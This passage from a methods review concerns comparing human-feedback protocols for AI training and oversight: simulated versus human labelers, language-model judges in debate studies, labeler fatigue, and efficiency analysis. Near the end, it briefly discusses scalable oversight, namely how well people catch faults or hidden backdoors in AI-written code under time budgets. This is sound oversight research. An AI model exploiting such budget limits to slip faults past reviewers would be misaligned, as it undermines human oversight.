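| Walker2d, medium-replay | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Opening a door | 84.0 | 85.6 |
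| Opening a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Sliding a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweeping a puck into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 |

The script was a good substitute on most of these tasks, but not on the one in the third row, which accounts for most of the average loss of three points. Without that row, the averages would be 73.7 and 72.9.

Half of the data behind that row comes from an expert, so an agent can do well just by copying the data. When Luu and colleagues gave an agent a reward of zero at every step, it still scored 100.7. Compared with that score, scripted labels improved the result by about 7 points, while human labels seem to have lowered it by about 10. These are averages of five runs with standard deviations of 7 or 8 points, so chance may account for part of the drop with human labels.

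At least two explanations are plausible. One is that some of the ten labels were wrong. If each has a 10% chance of being wrong, all ten are right only 35% of the time, and VOTP copies any mistake to many other pairs. A method that learns from hundreds of human labels might cope better with the same error rate. Another is that people preferred a way of walking that the official score doesn't reward, so the agent scored lower by doing what they asked.

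For these seven datasets, Luu and colleagues report results with human labels only for VOTP. On the third dataset, VOTP scored 90.8 with human labels, while two rival methods scored higher with scripted labels. LiRE scored 109.7, and P-IQL, which learns from the ten labels alone, scored 103.4. Their scores might have fallen as far as VOTP's did if they had used human labels, so these results don't show which method would do best on that dataset with people.

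VOTP's rivals did get human labels in two other tests. On another hopper dataset, every method learned from human preferences because the baselines had done badly even with many scripted labels. VOTP scored 91.1, a rival called FTB scored 90.5, and the next best scored 59.4. On a real robot arm, VOTP succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts at lifting a banana and 7 of 10 at opening a drawer, while P-IQL succeeded in 5 of 10 at each. With ten attempts per task, differences of that size could easily be luck.

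In the eight-person study by Kharyal and colleagues, their new algorithm and an older one both learned from human ratings, and the new one did better even though participants differed a good deal. This supports the simulated ranking of the two rating methods. The study did not test the simulated lead over preference methods, since no participants gave preferences.

The mathematical guarantee is similarly limited, because it applies only to noise-free ratings, where every clip in a higher class really is better than every clip in a lower one. With such ratings, the person's true reward function is always among the solutions the algorithm can reach. Once someone rates a worse clip above a better one, their true reward function no longer fits their ratings perfectly.

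A human check can also become a simulation by accident. The volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* saw each clip's true score above it, and a volunteer who follows those scores labels clips the same way the script does. If human and scripted results agree in such a study, people may share the reward's priorities, or they may have read the answer off the screen.

### Savings counted in oracle queries

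Some papers measure efficiency in "oracle queries", a term that doesn't specify whether a person answers them. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* that their method, ROVED, matches oracle-only methods with 50–80% fewer queries. If the system reuses what it learned on one task for a related one, the combined saving rises to 75–90%.

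ROVED gets most of its labels from a small helper model that scores how well an image matches a description such as "open the door". The helper adds up its scores over each clip and labels the clip with the higher total as preferred. The system then compares this label with the reward model's prediction, keeping the label if the two agree and reversing it if they strongly disagree. It may send pairs in between to the oracle, within a set budget, and it also uses the oracle's answers to help retrain the helper.

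According to Ghosh and colleagues, the oracle may be a person or a large vision-language model. Asking fewer questions saves very different amounts of money in the two cases. In an invented example, a project would normally need 10,000 answers. A person who takes 4.8 seconds per answer and earns $20 an hour would cost about $267, so avoiding 80% of the questions saves $213. A large model that costs a tenth of a cent per answer would cost $10, so avoiding the same share saves $8.

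We have to subtract the cost of the helper from that saving. Running it is probably cheap: in a similar step, the video model that Luu and colleagues used processed 50,000 clips in about 20 minutes on one graphics card. But someone has to choose the helper, write the descriptions and tune the thresholds for trusting labels, and a day of an engineer's time could cost more than $213. This fixed cost would matter much less on a large project or across many related tasks.

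The remaining questions are also likely to be harder than average, because the system sends the oracle pairs on which the reward model is uncertain. If each takes a person twice as long as an ordinary question, asking 80% fewer questions saves only 60% of the time. If each takes five times as long, it saves no time. People would also make more mistakes on these pairs, and those mistakes would feed into the helper's training. A perfect oracle is no slower or less accurate on hard pairs, so results obtained with one would overstate what the method saves with people.

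A count of queries can also omit other kinds of help. The method in *Residual Reward Models* starts from a rough guess at the reward and uses preferences to correct it. One version learned its guess from 50 demonstrations, and another used the best of five reward functions written by GPT-5. The baseline, PEBBLE, had no such guess. The method may really need fewer preferences, but the demonstrations also took human work.

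### Language models in place of human judges

In debate research, a language model often stands in for the human judge. Carro and colleagues used both human and language-model judges on the same material. Judges chose between two statements about a technology such as quantum computing or lab-grown embryo models. They then read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments in both protocols.

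The human results favor debate, but the two groups started from different places.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Right answers abandoned | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average pay per hour | £16.93 | £11.48 |

Much of the difference at the start came from people who held a false belief about the technology in general. Those in the debate group got only 20% of the specific questions right beforehand, compared with 37.5% for those in the consultancy group. The debate group had more wrong answers to correct, which makes a large gain easier. The final scores are only 9 points apart, and with groups of this size the true difference could be from about 6 points in favor of consultancy to 24 in favor of debate.

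The counts of changed answers allow a fairer comparison. If both groups had started at 50% accuracy and had corrected wrong answers and abandoned right ones at the rates in the table, debate would have ended at 62% and consultancy at 49%. Debate's gain would have been 12 points instead of 16, but its final lead over consultancy would have been larger. Debate's advantage came from judges keeping the right answers they already had, since it was no better at correcting wrong ones (35% against 41%). People who talked to a consultant gave up 44% of their right answers, and their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 while their accuracy slipped.

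The results with model judges were not consistent in this way. Carro and colleagues tested the judges both in their normal state and with a system prompt that gave each one a true or false general belief about the technology.

| Judge | Accuracy before and after debate, normal state | Accuracy before and after debate, assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
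| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Without assigned beliefs, these models already knew most of the answers, so they were poor substitutes for people who started near 50%. Assigning beliefs fixed the starting point but didn't make the models respond as people did. Human judges with a false general belief went from 20% right to 44% after a debate. Claude Sonnet 4 with an assigned false belief went from 13% to 8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 4% to 20%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the prompt may have confused the models, because it included instructions both to answer from the assigned belief and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough.

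A researcher who used only Gemini 2.5 Pro with assigned beliefs would have concluded that debate helps by about 10 points, close to the human result. With Claude Sonnet 4, the same researcher would have found no benefit. Claude Sonnet 4 also failed to reproduce the human ranking of the two protocols. In its normal state, its accuracy fell after debate and also after consultancy (from 84.4% to 76.6%).

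Simulated groups can differ from human groups even more than simulated individuals differ from human individuals. When Carro and colleagues took majority votes from groups of three human judges, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. For three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with mixed beliefs, accuracy went from 50.5% to 53.8%, a change that could be due to chance. Copies of one model tend to share mistakes, which a vote can't remove.

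### When simulation is enough

Simulated labelers are usually enough to compare two algorithms that learn from the same kind of answer to the same questions. Both algorithms then rely on the same assumptions about the person and differ only in how well they cope with errors, which researchers can test directly. They should use a perfect labeler, several values of β with the error rates these produce, a few misclicks, and at least one bias that more labels won't correct, such as the Myopic setting. If one algorithm wins throughout the range of errors that people plausibly make, human labelers are unlikely to reverse the result. If the ranking changes within that range, the paper should give the break-even error rate, and a pilot can show whether people's error rate is above or below it.

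Simulation is also a cheap way to find faults before paying anyone. A method that fails with perfect labels will seldom do better with people, although this happened on the hopper dataset where scripted labels didn't work.

Other comparisons need human data. If the arms use different forms of feedback, someone has to measure how noisy and slow people are at each one before the scripts can be fair. If one arm picks its own questions, the measurements have to come from the kind of questions it picks. A method that relies on ten labels needs to be tested with labels from several people, because one careless person could change the result. A simulation can support a claim about human time only if someone has timed people doing the task.

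The test with human labelers should include the strongest rival as well as the new method. Testing only the new method shows whether it still works with people, but not whether it still beats the rival, whose performance may drop less when people replace the simulated labelers. If there isn't enough money to repeat every task, the best ones to repeat are those with the largest simulated lead and those where a wrong label would do the most damage.

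A useful first step with language-model judges is to collect human answers to a sample of the same questions under each protocol. The model should match people's starting accuracy, how often they correct a wrong answer and how often they abandon a right one. Overall accuracy can hide large differences in the last two rates. Using several unrelated models also helps, because a result that appears with only one of them is probably specific to that model.

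Until a result has been tested with people, papers should state which labeler produced it. They should report "80% fewer queries to a scripted labeler", which readers can assess, rather than "80% less human feedback", which depends on the assumption that people would have answered as the script did.

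## Running a comparison with human participants

Unlike copies of a script, two groups of people always differ, and one person can work quite differently at the start and end of an afternoon. Good study design keeps these differences from affecting mostly one protocol.

### Recruiting and assigning people

Participants in every arm should come from the same pool, to keep both their expertise and their goodwill toward the researchers equal. If researchers test the new protocol on colleagues and the old one on strangers, the colleagues' goodwill gives the new protocol an advantage.

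Researchers should then assign people at random and run all the arms over the same period. If people choose for themselves, the more able ones may volunteer for the harder protocol, which would make that protocol look better than it is. Adding an arm later, as Michael and colleagues did with consultancy, is also risky because a team usually gets better at running an experiment as it goes, which helps whichever protocol comes last.

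### The same people or different people in each arm

Each participant can use one protocol or all of them. With separate groups, nobody carries habits from one protocol to the next, but the study needs many more people. The number in each group is about

n = 2·(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

where d is the difference between the protocols divided by the standard deviation among people. For a test at the usual 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference and 1.645 for a 95% chance.

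*Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) compared two groups of about 300 students on a test of attention. The study had a 95% chance of detecting a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. For those values, the formula gives 289 people per group, or 578 in all.

If the same people use both protocols, the total number of people needed is 2·(1 − r)·(z₁ + z₂)² / d², where r is the correlation between a person's scores under the two. With r = 0.5, about 145 people would be enough, a quarter as many as with separate groups. The drawback is that the order of the protocols can affect the scores, because practice can raise scores on the second and fatigue can lower them.

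The standard remedy is counterbalancing, in which half the participants start with each protocol. This works if each protocol has the same effect on the other when it comes first. But scoring answers against a checklist might teach people what to look for when they later compare answers, while comparing first might teach them little about scoring. If so, the results would still favor comparisons despite the counterbalancing.

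### Practice, fatigue and attention

Order effects can be as large as the differences researchers hope to measure. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied 360 specialists who read the mammograms of more than a million women. The specialists took 73.7 seconds per woman at the start of a session, 64.4 by the 20th woman and 55.1 by the 200th. The drop over the first 20 is 13%, more than the 9% difference in time that CH-Wang and colleagues found between highlighting passages and choosing an answer. These were experienced readers, so new labelers would probably speed up more. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suspect that the readers became quicker to stop searching, but reading times alone can't distinguish this from an increase in skill.

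Fatigue did not clearly reduce the share of cancers that specialists found over 200 consecutive women, which was more than two hours of work for most of them. The odds of detection changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five further women. If that rate held throughout, the factor over 200 women would be about 0.92 (95% interval 0.79 to 1.03), so a modest decline is possible. The specialists also chose when to rest, which paid labelers on a fixed shift often can't do.

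But they called back fewer women for more tests as a session went on, from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th case, and most of the drop was in false alarms. A break of 20 minutes or more partly reversed it. If labelers behave similarly, a long session would matter more for a protocol that asks them to flag errors than for one that makes them choose between two answers, because they can flag fewer errors as they tire but must still make every choice.

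Attention can also fade within minutes. In the experiment by Robison and colleagues, students watched characters flash on a screen for nine minutes and pressed a key whenever they saw a zero, which was one time in six. The researchers measured sensitivity, or how well people told zeros from other characters, as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. Without feedback, d′ fell by 0.17 from each block of trials to the next, or about 0.7 over the five blocks. A second group saw an accuracy score in the ten-second break after each block, and its d′ fell by only 0.03 per block.

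An interface that shows labelers how well they are doing could therefore keep them more attentive, whatever kind of feedback they are giving. If only one arm has such a display, the comparison favors that arm. Even without a display, researchers need to count false alarms as well as misses. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites an argument that much of the usual decline in detection comes from growing reluctance to respond, with little loss of sensitivity, and researchers can't separate the two by counting misses alone.

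### Lawyers with rubrics and preferences

*JudgmentBench* is a good example of a study in which the same people used both protocols. Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause. For each task, a lawyer received three answers that the researchers intended to be excellent, good and intermediate. Under one protocol, the lawyer scored each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria worth set numbers of points. Under the other, the lawyer chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs, with no ties allowed.

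Each lawyer received the tasks in random order. Software picked the first protocol at random and switched protocols after each task, which spread the effects of practice and tiredness about evenly across the two protocols. No lawyer judged the same task under both protocols, so nobody could reuse an earlier verdict.

Lawyers could skip tasks outside their expertise, but the next task they completed still had to use the protocol whose turn it was, so they couldn't avoid rubrics altogether. They could still have skipped tasks with long rubrics (the longest had 26 criteria), which would have made the rubric arm easier. The researchers list skip rates for each task, from 0% to 22%, but don't split them by protocol.

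| | Rubric scores | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments collected | 1,539 | 1,530 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |
| Pairs in the intended order, before pooling | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.150 | 0.908 |

The gap looks much wider in the last row than in the row above it. To pool the judgments on each task, the researchers averaged the rubric scores at each quality level and fitted the Bradley-Terry rule to the preferences. They then correlated the resulting order of the three levels with the intended order. About 17 lawyers judged each task under each protocol, and pooling that many judgments magnifies a small advantage. If 17 people vote independently, the majority is right 93% of the time when each person is right 66.9% of the time, but only 64% of the time when each is right 54.2% of the time.

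The correlation is also a coarse measure. With three levels and no ties, it can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1 for any one task. The last row is relevant to a project that can afford 17 experts per task, but for a project that collects one judgment per item, the relevant difference is between 54.2% and 66.9%.

The times also need careful interpretation, because a rubric score covers one answer and a preference covers two. Here the amount of reading was about equal, because each judgment under either protocol involved one new answer on average. Three answers make three pairs, and a lawyer read two new answers for the first pair, one for the second and none for the third. In a project where every pair contained two new answers, a preference would probably take longer than 1.92 minutes.

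The number of pairs also grows faster than the number of answers. Six answers make 15 pairs, which would take 28.8 minutes to compare at 1.92 minutes each, while scoring the six answers would take 28.4 minutes. With more than six answers, comparing every pair takes longer than scoring each answer once. Many projects don't need every pair, but researchers need to decide how many to use before they can say which protocol is faster.

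### Whose idea of quality?

The researchers built differences in quality into the answers, because defining quality by either protocol would have decided the comparison in advance. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities, including precision and nuance. An attorney with over 30 years of experience judged the resulting differences realistic. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 compare answers in pairs, and it preferred the excellent answer to the good one 69 times out of 100. Because this check used preferences, one of the two protocols under test, it may have given that protocol an advantage by confirming that the differences were visible side by side.

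Lawyers with at least 20 years of experience preferred the supposedly better answer only 55.7% of the time. That group was small, so this may be due to chance, or the prompt may have produced something senior lawyers care less about.

The rubrics had a different disadvantage, because other lawyers had written them earlier, without these particular differences in mind. When the researchers compared answers of different quality on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. A rubric designed to separate these answers might have done much better. But the 4.73 minutes exclude the time spent writing the rubrics, so the figure understates the time that protocol takes.

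Length is the most serious problem. In 99.3% of the original pairs, the answer with the higher intended quality was also longer. To test the effect of length, the researchers replaced the weaker answer in 300 pairs with a new version that was longer than the excellent one, then had 12 of the lawyers rejudge them. The share of choices favoring the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

The researchers estimate that about 66% of the original advantage over chance is associated with length. Removing that share of the advantage would lower the full study's 66.9% to about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54.2%. But the estimate is uncertain, and longer legal answers may be better because they cover more exceptions. Rubric scores could also depend on length, since a longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion. The lawyers didn't score the lengthened answers with rubrics, so we can't tell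 which protocol the added length would have hurt more.

Preferences were clearly faster than these rubrics, although the researchers acknowledge that shortcuts such as picking the longer answer may explain part of the time saved. The evidence that preferences are also more accurate is much weaker than the gap between 0.908 and 0.150 suggests.

### Training, interfaces and ten experts

An unfamiliar protocol usually takes longer to learn. Giving both arms the same short tutorial favors the simpler protocol, while giving the complicated one extra training without counting the time favors the complicated one. Researchers could train everyone to the same standard and report how many minutes it took.

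Giving participants the same training on each protocol doesn't ensure that the interfaces are equally good. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people check the work of an AI agent that uses a web browser. They redesigned the display after two rounds of user studies and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster with the new display, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The task was the same with either display, so a better interface can produce a time saving that readers could easily attribute to a new protocol.

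In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested a new protocol with an elaborate interface. People explore a map of all the clips of a simulated robot and compare one group of clips with another, instead of comparing two clips. Ten people with at least a year's experience in reinforcement learning used both this tool and a plain pairwise one. After 30 minutes of training covering both tools, they gave feedback with each for 21 minutes, split into seven three-minute rounds. The task was to teach a one-legged robot to move to the right.

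In equal time, participants produced 86.7% more preferences with the groupwise tool than with the pairwise tool. Of the groupwise preferences, 10.8% were wrong, compared with 12.8% of the pairwise ones. Software inflates the groupwise count, as it does with CH-Wang and colleagues' training pairs, because each choice between groups generates as many pairs as the larger group has clips.

The robots trained with the groupwise tool earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for the pairwise tool, and the groupwise tool did better for seven of the ten people. Kompatscher and colleagues say the sample is too small to claim statistical significance. If both tools were equally likely to do better for each person, a split at least as uneven as seven to three would occur 34% of the time.

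How many people would have been enough? Suppose the new tool really does better for 70% of people. For an 80% chance of detecting this with the same kind of test, the study would need about

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 47

people. With only ten, at least nine would have to do better with the new tool before the result counted as significant, and the chance of that is about 15%. So a failure to reach significance was likely even if the tool is as good as it looks.

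Random variation in training adds to the uncertainty. Kompatscher and colleagues also ran simulations in which a script gave the feedback. On the same robot, the final rewards had standard deviations of 471 with pairwise feedback and 443 with interactive groupwise feedback. Both are larger than the 395-point gap between the two averages in the human study. Training several robots from each person's recorded feedback would reduce this noise without recruiting more people.

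The order of the tools is unclear. Kompatscher and colleagues write in one place that the pairwise session came first and in another that they counterbalanced the order. If everyone started with the pairwise tool, they had already spent 21 minutes judging this robot before they used the new groupwise tool, which would favor the groupwise tool. Reporting how many people started with each tool would settle this.

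### Time limits and unfinished answers

A time limit tends to favor the faster protocol, but how much depends on how unfinished answers are handled. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied the review of default judgments, which are rulings against people who haven't responded to a lawsuit. In their experiment, 66 law students reviewed debt cases and decided whether each of seven legal requirements was satisfied. One group had recommendations from an AI assistant, with quotations from the case files, and the other worked without them.

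Much of the design was careful. The researchers assigned students at random and gave everyone the same 80-minute training before sending the two groups to separate rooms. Accuracy was about 5.3 percentage points higher among students with the assistant, and they took 25.9% less time per requirement.

Each case had a ten-minute limit, after which the software marked any unfinished requirement as "satisfied". A slower arm would leave more requirements unfinished. Every defect among them would count as a miss, but the requirements without defects could not produce false alarms. In a made-up example, people in both arms correctly judge 90% of the requirements they finish, whether or not there is a defect. The slower arm leaves 10% of requirements unfinished and the faster arm leaves 2%.

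| | Slower arm | Faster arm |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught | 81.0% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy if half the items have defects | 86.0% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy if 6% of the items have defects | 90.4% | 90.1% |

The default penalizes the slower arm in the first two rows. In the last row it helps that arm slightly, because "satisfied" is correct 94% of the time, more often than the participants are.

The court data resemble the last row. By the researchers' labels, about 6% of the requirements had defects. Going by their precision and recall figures, students without the assistant made about 165 wrong decisions, and only 22 of those were missed defects. The rest were false alarms, which an automatic "satisfied" can't cause. The default therefore explains little of the assistant's lead in accuracy and may have narrowed it, but it could have contributed to the smaller gap in defects caught (75 of 89 with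 the assistant, 67 without).

Worledge and colleagues don't report how many requirements ran out of time. Students without the assistant averaged about 49 seconds per requirement, or a little under six minutes per case, so most of them probably finished. If they had been given the four minutes per case that real court staff average, many more requirements would have received the default answer. A time limit also hides part of the difference in speed between protocols, because nobody can take longer than the limit.

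The simplest solution is to record unfinished items as unfinished. Researchers can then calculate the results twice, once counting every unfinished item as right and once counting them all as wrong. If the same protocol wins both times, the choice of default doesn't matter.

### Pay and exclusions

Paying per item rewards speed and favors protocols in which careless work is hard to spot. Researchers can spot a careless correction by reading it, but they can't tell a random click on one of two answers from a real preference. A flat fee for a fixed number of items has a similar effect, since people using a slower protocol earn less per hour and have more reason to hurry. Hourly pay mostly avoids this problem. In *JudgmentBench*, some lawyers typically earned $100 to $150 an hour and others worked unpaid through their firms, but this difference couldn't favor either protocol by much because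 every lawyer alternated between them.

Exclusions tend to help the more confusing protocol. If 15% of people misunderstand it and the researchers drop everyone who fails a comprehension check, the remaining people will make it look easy to use. Researchers should apply the same exclusion rule in every arm, choose it before they see the data, and report how many people it removed from each arm. Robison and colleagues decided in advance to exclude students whose false-alarm rate was higher than their hit rate, and reported that this removed 13 from the feedback group and 16 from the other. Because these numbers are so similar, the exclusions are very unlikely to have produced the main result.

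The counts in the court experiment are harder to follow. Sixty-six students reviewing 12 cases each would produce 792 reviews, but the analysis covers 408, with 204 in each arm. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Readers would need to know whether the missing reviews came from other conditions, unfinished sessions or exclusions.

Sometimes only part of a record needs to be excluded. *JudgmentBench* excluded 56 evaluations of more than 30 minutes from its total of hours worked but kept the judgments. The longest was recorded as 54 hours, presumably because someone had left a browser open.

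### Reporting the human side

Many papers leave out the details readers need to check a human comparison. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 101 papers that introduced tests in which AI models answer questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people it was based on. Only one mentioned a time limit for its annotators.

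They then measured how much such details matter, using 960 questions from ten of the tests. People answered 66.9% of the questions correctly when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked. Of the 20 AI models tested, 13 beat the first human score but only six beat the second. If two feedback protocols were compared under viewing conditions this different, the conditions could easily affect the results more than the protocols themselves.

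Participants may not match a published human score even under generous conditions. On V\*, a test of small details in large images, the published human accuracy was 98.95%, while the best result Kang and colleagues obtained was 60.6%. Their participants saw the images at a fixed size, which may have made some details impossible to see. Kang and colleagues recommend letting people zoom in on such images or labeling the score as limited by the display.

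Two reporting standards cover much of what is missing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), written for reports on AI models, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, and what resources they could use. It also asks for any differences between the human test and the AI's test. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviewed three years of language research in which people judged long AI-written texts. It found clear gaps in reporting, even though it gave credit for any information at all. It offers 20 criteria as a minimum template.

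Both were designed for studies with one human test. A comparison of feedback protocols has at least two, so it should report these details separately for each arm, along with how participants came to be in that arm and which protocol they used first.

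## Testing and reporting an efficiency claim

After measuring error rates and times in both arms, researchers have to combine them into a result and check how much that result depends on those measurements. A small invented example shows each step.

### Two invented protocols

A team needs pairwise choices between chatbot answers. Labelers pick the better answer under both protocols, but under the guided protocol they first go through a short checklist of common faults, which the plain protocol omits. In a pilot, 60 people in each arm answer 20 questions whose correct answers the team knows.

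| | Plain | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 20% | 10% |
| Time per answer | 60 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Set-up, including training | 2 hours | 20 hours |

Suppose that either protocol would reach the team's target with 5,000 error-free answers, and that errors raise this number as the information formula in the first section predicts. The human hours needed are then

T = s + N·t / (3600·[1 − H(e)])

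where s is the set-up time in hours, N is the number of error-free answers, t is the seconds per answer and e is the error rate. An answer carries at most 0.278 bits under the plain protocol and 0.531 under the guided one, so the team needs about 18,000 plain answers or 9,400 guided ones. The plain protocol takes just under 302 hours and the guided one just over 229. Guided labeling wins by about 72 hours, or 24%.

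### Changing one assumption at a time

The simplest test is to change one number, keep the rest fixed, and find the value at which the winner changes. Health economists call this threshold analysis, and *The Conventional Cost‐Effectiveness and Distributional Cost‐Effectiveness of Semaglutide for Obesity Treatment* uses it to find how cheap the drug would have to be to count as good value. Applied to feedback protocols, it gives the break-even points between them.

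| Assumption | Estimate | Break-even point | 95% range from the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain error rate | 20% | 16.0% | 16.1% to 23.9% |
| Guided error rate | 10% | 14.8% | 7.1% to 12.9% |
| Plain seconds per answer | 60 | 45.5 | 55 to 65 |
| Guided seconds per answer | 80 | 108 | 74 to 86 |
| Guided set-up hours | 20 | 92 | Not sampled |
| Error-free answers needed | 5,000 | about 1,000 | Not sampled |

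The ranges for errors account for each person giving 20 answers, using the same correction as the section on noise (ρ = 0.1). The ranges for time assume that people's average speeds have a standard deviation of 30%. No break-even point falls inside its range, although the one for plain errors is only just outside. The last row is most likely to matter to another team, since a project that needs only 500 error-free answers should use the plain protocol.

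Teams that haven't run a pilot study have to take the range of error rates they test from published work. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites evidence that human labelers disagree about 25% of the time. That corresponds to an error rate of about 15% under the agreement formula in the section on noise, so a test that stops at 10% is too lenient.

The steps in β also have to be large enough to change the labeler's error rate noticeably. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) varied the temperature of its simulated labeler, which is the inverse of β. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.1 did not affect performance, but for a pair that was labeled correctly 90% of the time, that change only lowers accuracy to 88%. Doubling the temperature lowers it to 75%, and performance fell at that setting.

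### Changing two together

Changing two assumptions together can reverse a result that neither change would reverse alone. The next table gives the hours guided labeling saves at different pairs of error rates. A negative number means plain labeling is faster.

| | Guided error 7% | Guided error 10% | Guided error 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain error 16% | 35 | 1 | −41 |
| Plain error 20% | 106 | 72 | 31 |
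| Plain error 24% | 213 | 179 | 138 |

The top right corner is quite plausible. If the team planted the kinds of mistakes on its checklist, the pilot made guided labelers look more accurate than they would be on ordinary answers. If those mistakes were also hard to spot without a checklist, plain labelers may have looked worse than usual. This one flaw in the pilot would then move both error rates toward that corner.

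Many researchers vary only one assumption at a time in their sensitivity analyses. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) counted 9 such analyses among 33 papers in computer science and 8 among 18 in economics and finance.

### Carrying the pilot's uncertainty into the result

Uncertainty in the pilot's estimate of the plain error rate contributes a standard deviation of 42 hours to the estimated saving. The guided error rate contributes 18 hours, and the two time estimates contribute 12 and 8. If these uncertainties are independent, their squares add, so the saving of 72 hours has a standard deviation of about 48. The 95% interval runs from 22 hours lost to 167 hours saved, and there is roughly a 93% chance that guided labeling is faster.

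This approximation treats the formula as a straight line. A more thorough method repeatedly draws random values for all the inputs and counts how often each protocol wins. According to *State-transition and simulation-based modeling approaches for simulating the progression of dental caries*, health researchers usually make 1,000 to 10,000 draws. They take probabilities from a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, and costs from a gamma distribution, which is never negative.

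Neither method accounts for uncertainty about the formula itself. The 93% depends on errors being random and on both protocols needing the same 5,000 error-free answers. *Strategies to identify individuals with monogenic diabetes* reports dropping a planned analysis based on random draws, because the draws could not capture the main uncertainties in the model and the result would have been misleading. Random draws would also be misleading in a feedback study that hasn't checked for shared bias. In Li and colleagues' robotics experiments, changing the pattern of errors could reverse a ranking even at the same error rate, so at least one test should change the pattern.

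### Break-even prices for a human label

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, calculated break-even points for two ways of estimating how often a language model is right. In a direct audit, people check a random sample of the model's answers. In a judge-assisted audit, a second model judges a much larger sample, and people check enough of those answers to measure how often the judge wrongly accepts or rejects one.

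On a test of general knowledge and reasoning, using a judge saved human labels for only 6 of 56 pairs of models, even assuming the judge was free to run. One judge was right 84% of the time but would still have required four times as many human labels as a direct audit. A judge that accepts nearly every answer has high accuracy when most answers are right, but it does little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

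After adding the cost of running the judges, Choi and colleagues found that the six pairs broke even when a human label cost about $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 and $21.55. Someone who pays $1 per label would therefore save money by using a judge for four of the 56 pairs. These thresholds favor the judge somewhat, because they leave out the cost of finding enough right and wrong answers to test it on. The study also used an answer key in place of human labelers, which treats human labels as always correct.

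### Quality at every budget

The invented comparison measured how many hours it takes to reach one target. In oversight, the number of hours is often fixed, and the unknown is how much people can catch in that time.

Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that the more central case is one where people could understand any one action by an AI system, given enough time, but there are far too many actions to spend that time on each. Shlegeris thinks this will be more common than the case that discussions of scalable oversight tend to imagine, in which no person could understand the system's actions. When there are too many actions, a developer has to set a budget per action, and a good protocol gets more oversight out of that budget. Shlegeris would like to see research on how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources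 put into it, for example when people search code for hidden backdoors.

A curve of quality against time lets readers compare protocols at every time budget, whereas a single point allows that comparison at only one. Suppose people checking AI-written code unaided catch a share 0.7·(1 − exp(−t/5)) of its faults in t minutes. With a debate, they spend the first four minutes reading and catch nothing. After that, the share they have caught by minute t is 0.9·(1 − exp(−(t − 4)/6)).

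| Minutes per item | Faults caught, unaided | Faults caught, debate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 14% |
| 10 | 61% | 57% |
| 11 | 62% | 62% |
| 20 | 69% | 84% |
| 30 | 70% | 89% |

The curves cross at 11 minutes per item. A developer with 1,000 items and 100 hours of human time has six minutes per item and should skip the debate, which would lower the share of faults caught from 49% to 26%. With 300 hours, or 18 minutes per item, the debate would raise the share from 68% to 81%. Two careful studies of these protocols, one allowing five minutes per item and the other twenty, would reach opposite conclusions, each correct for the time allowed.

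Curves also cross in real experiments. Mallen and Belrose, who adopted Shlegeris's framing, compared ways of getting a model to classify text. Showing the model a few cheaply labeled examples in its prompt gave about 58% accuracy at every budget from $5 to $4,097. Training the model on labels wasn't possible with $5. Training did about as well as prompting with $17 (60%) and reached 87% at the largest budget.

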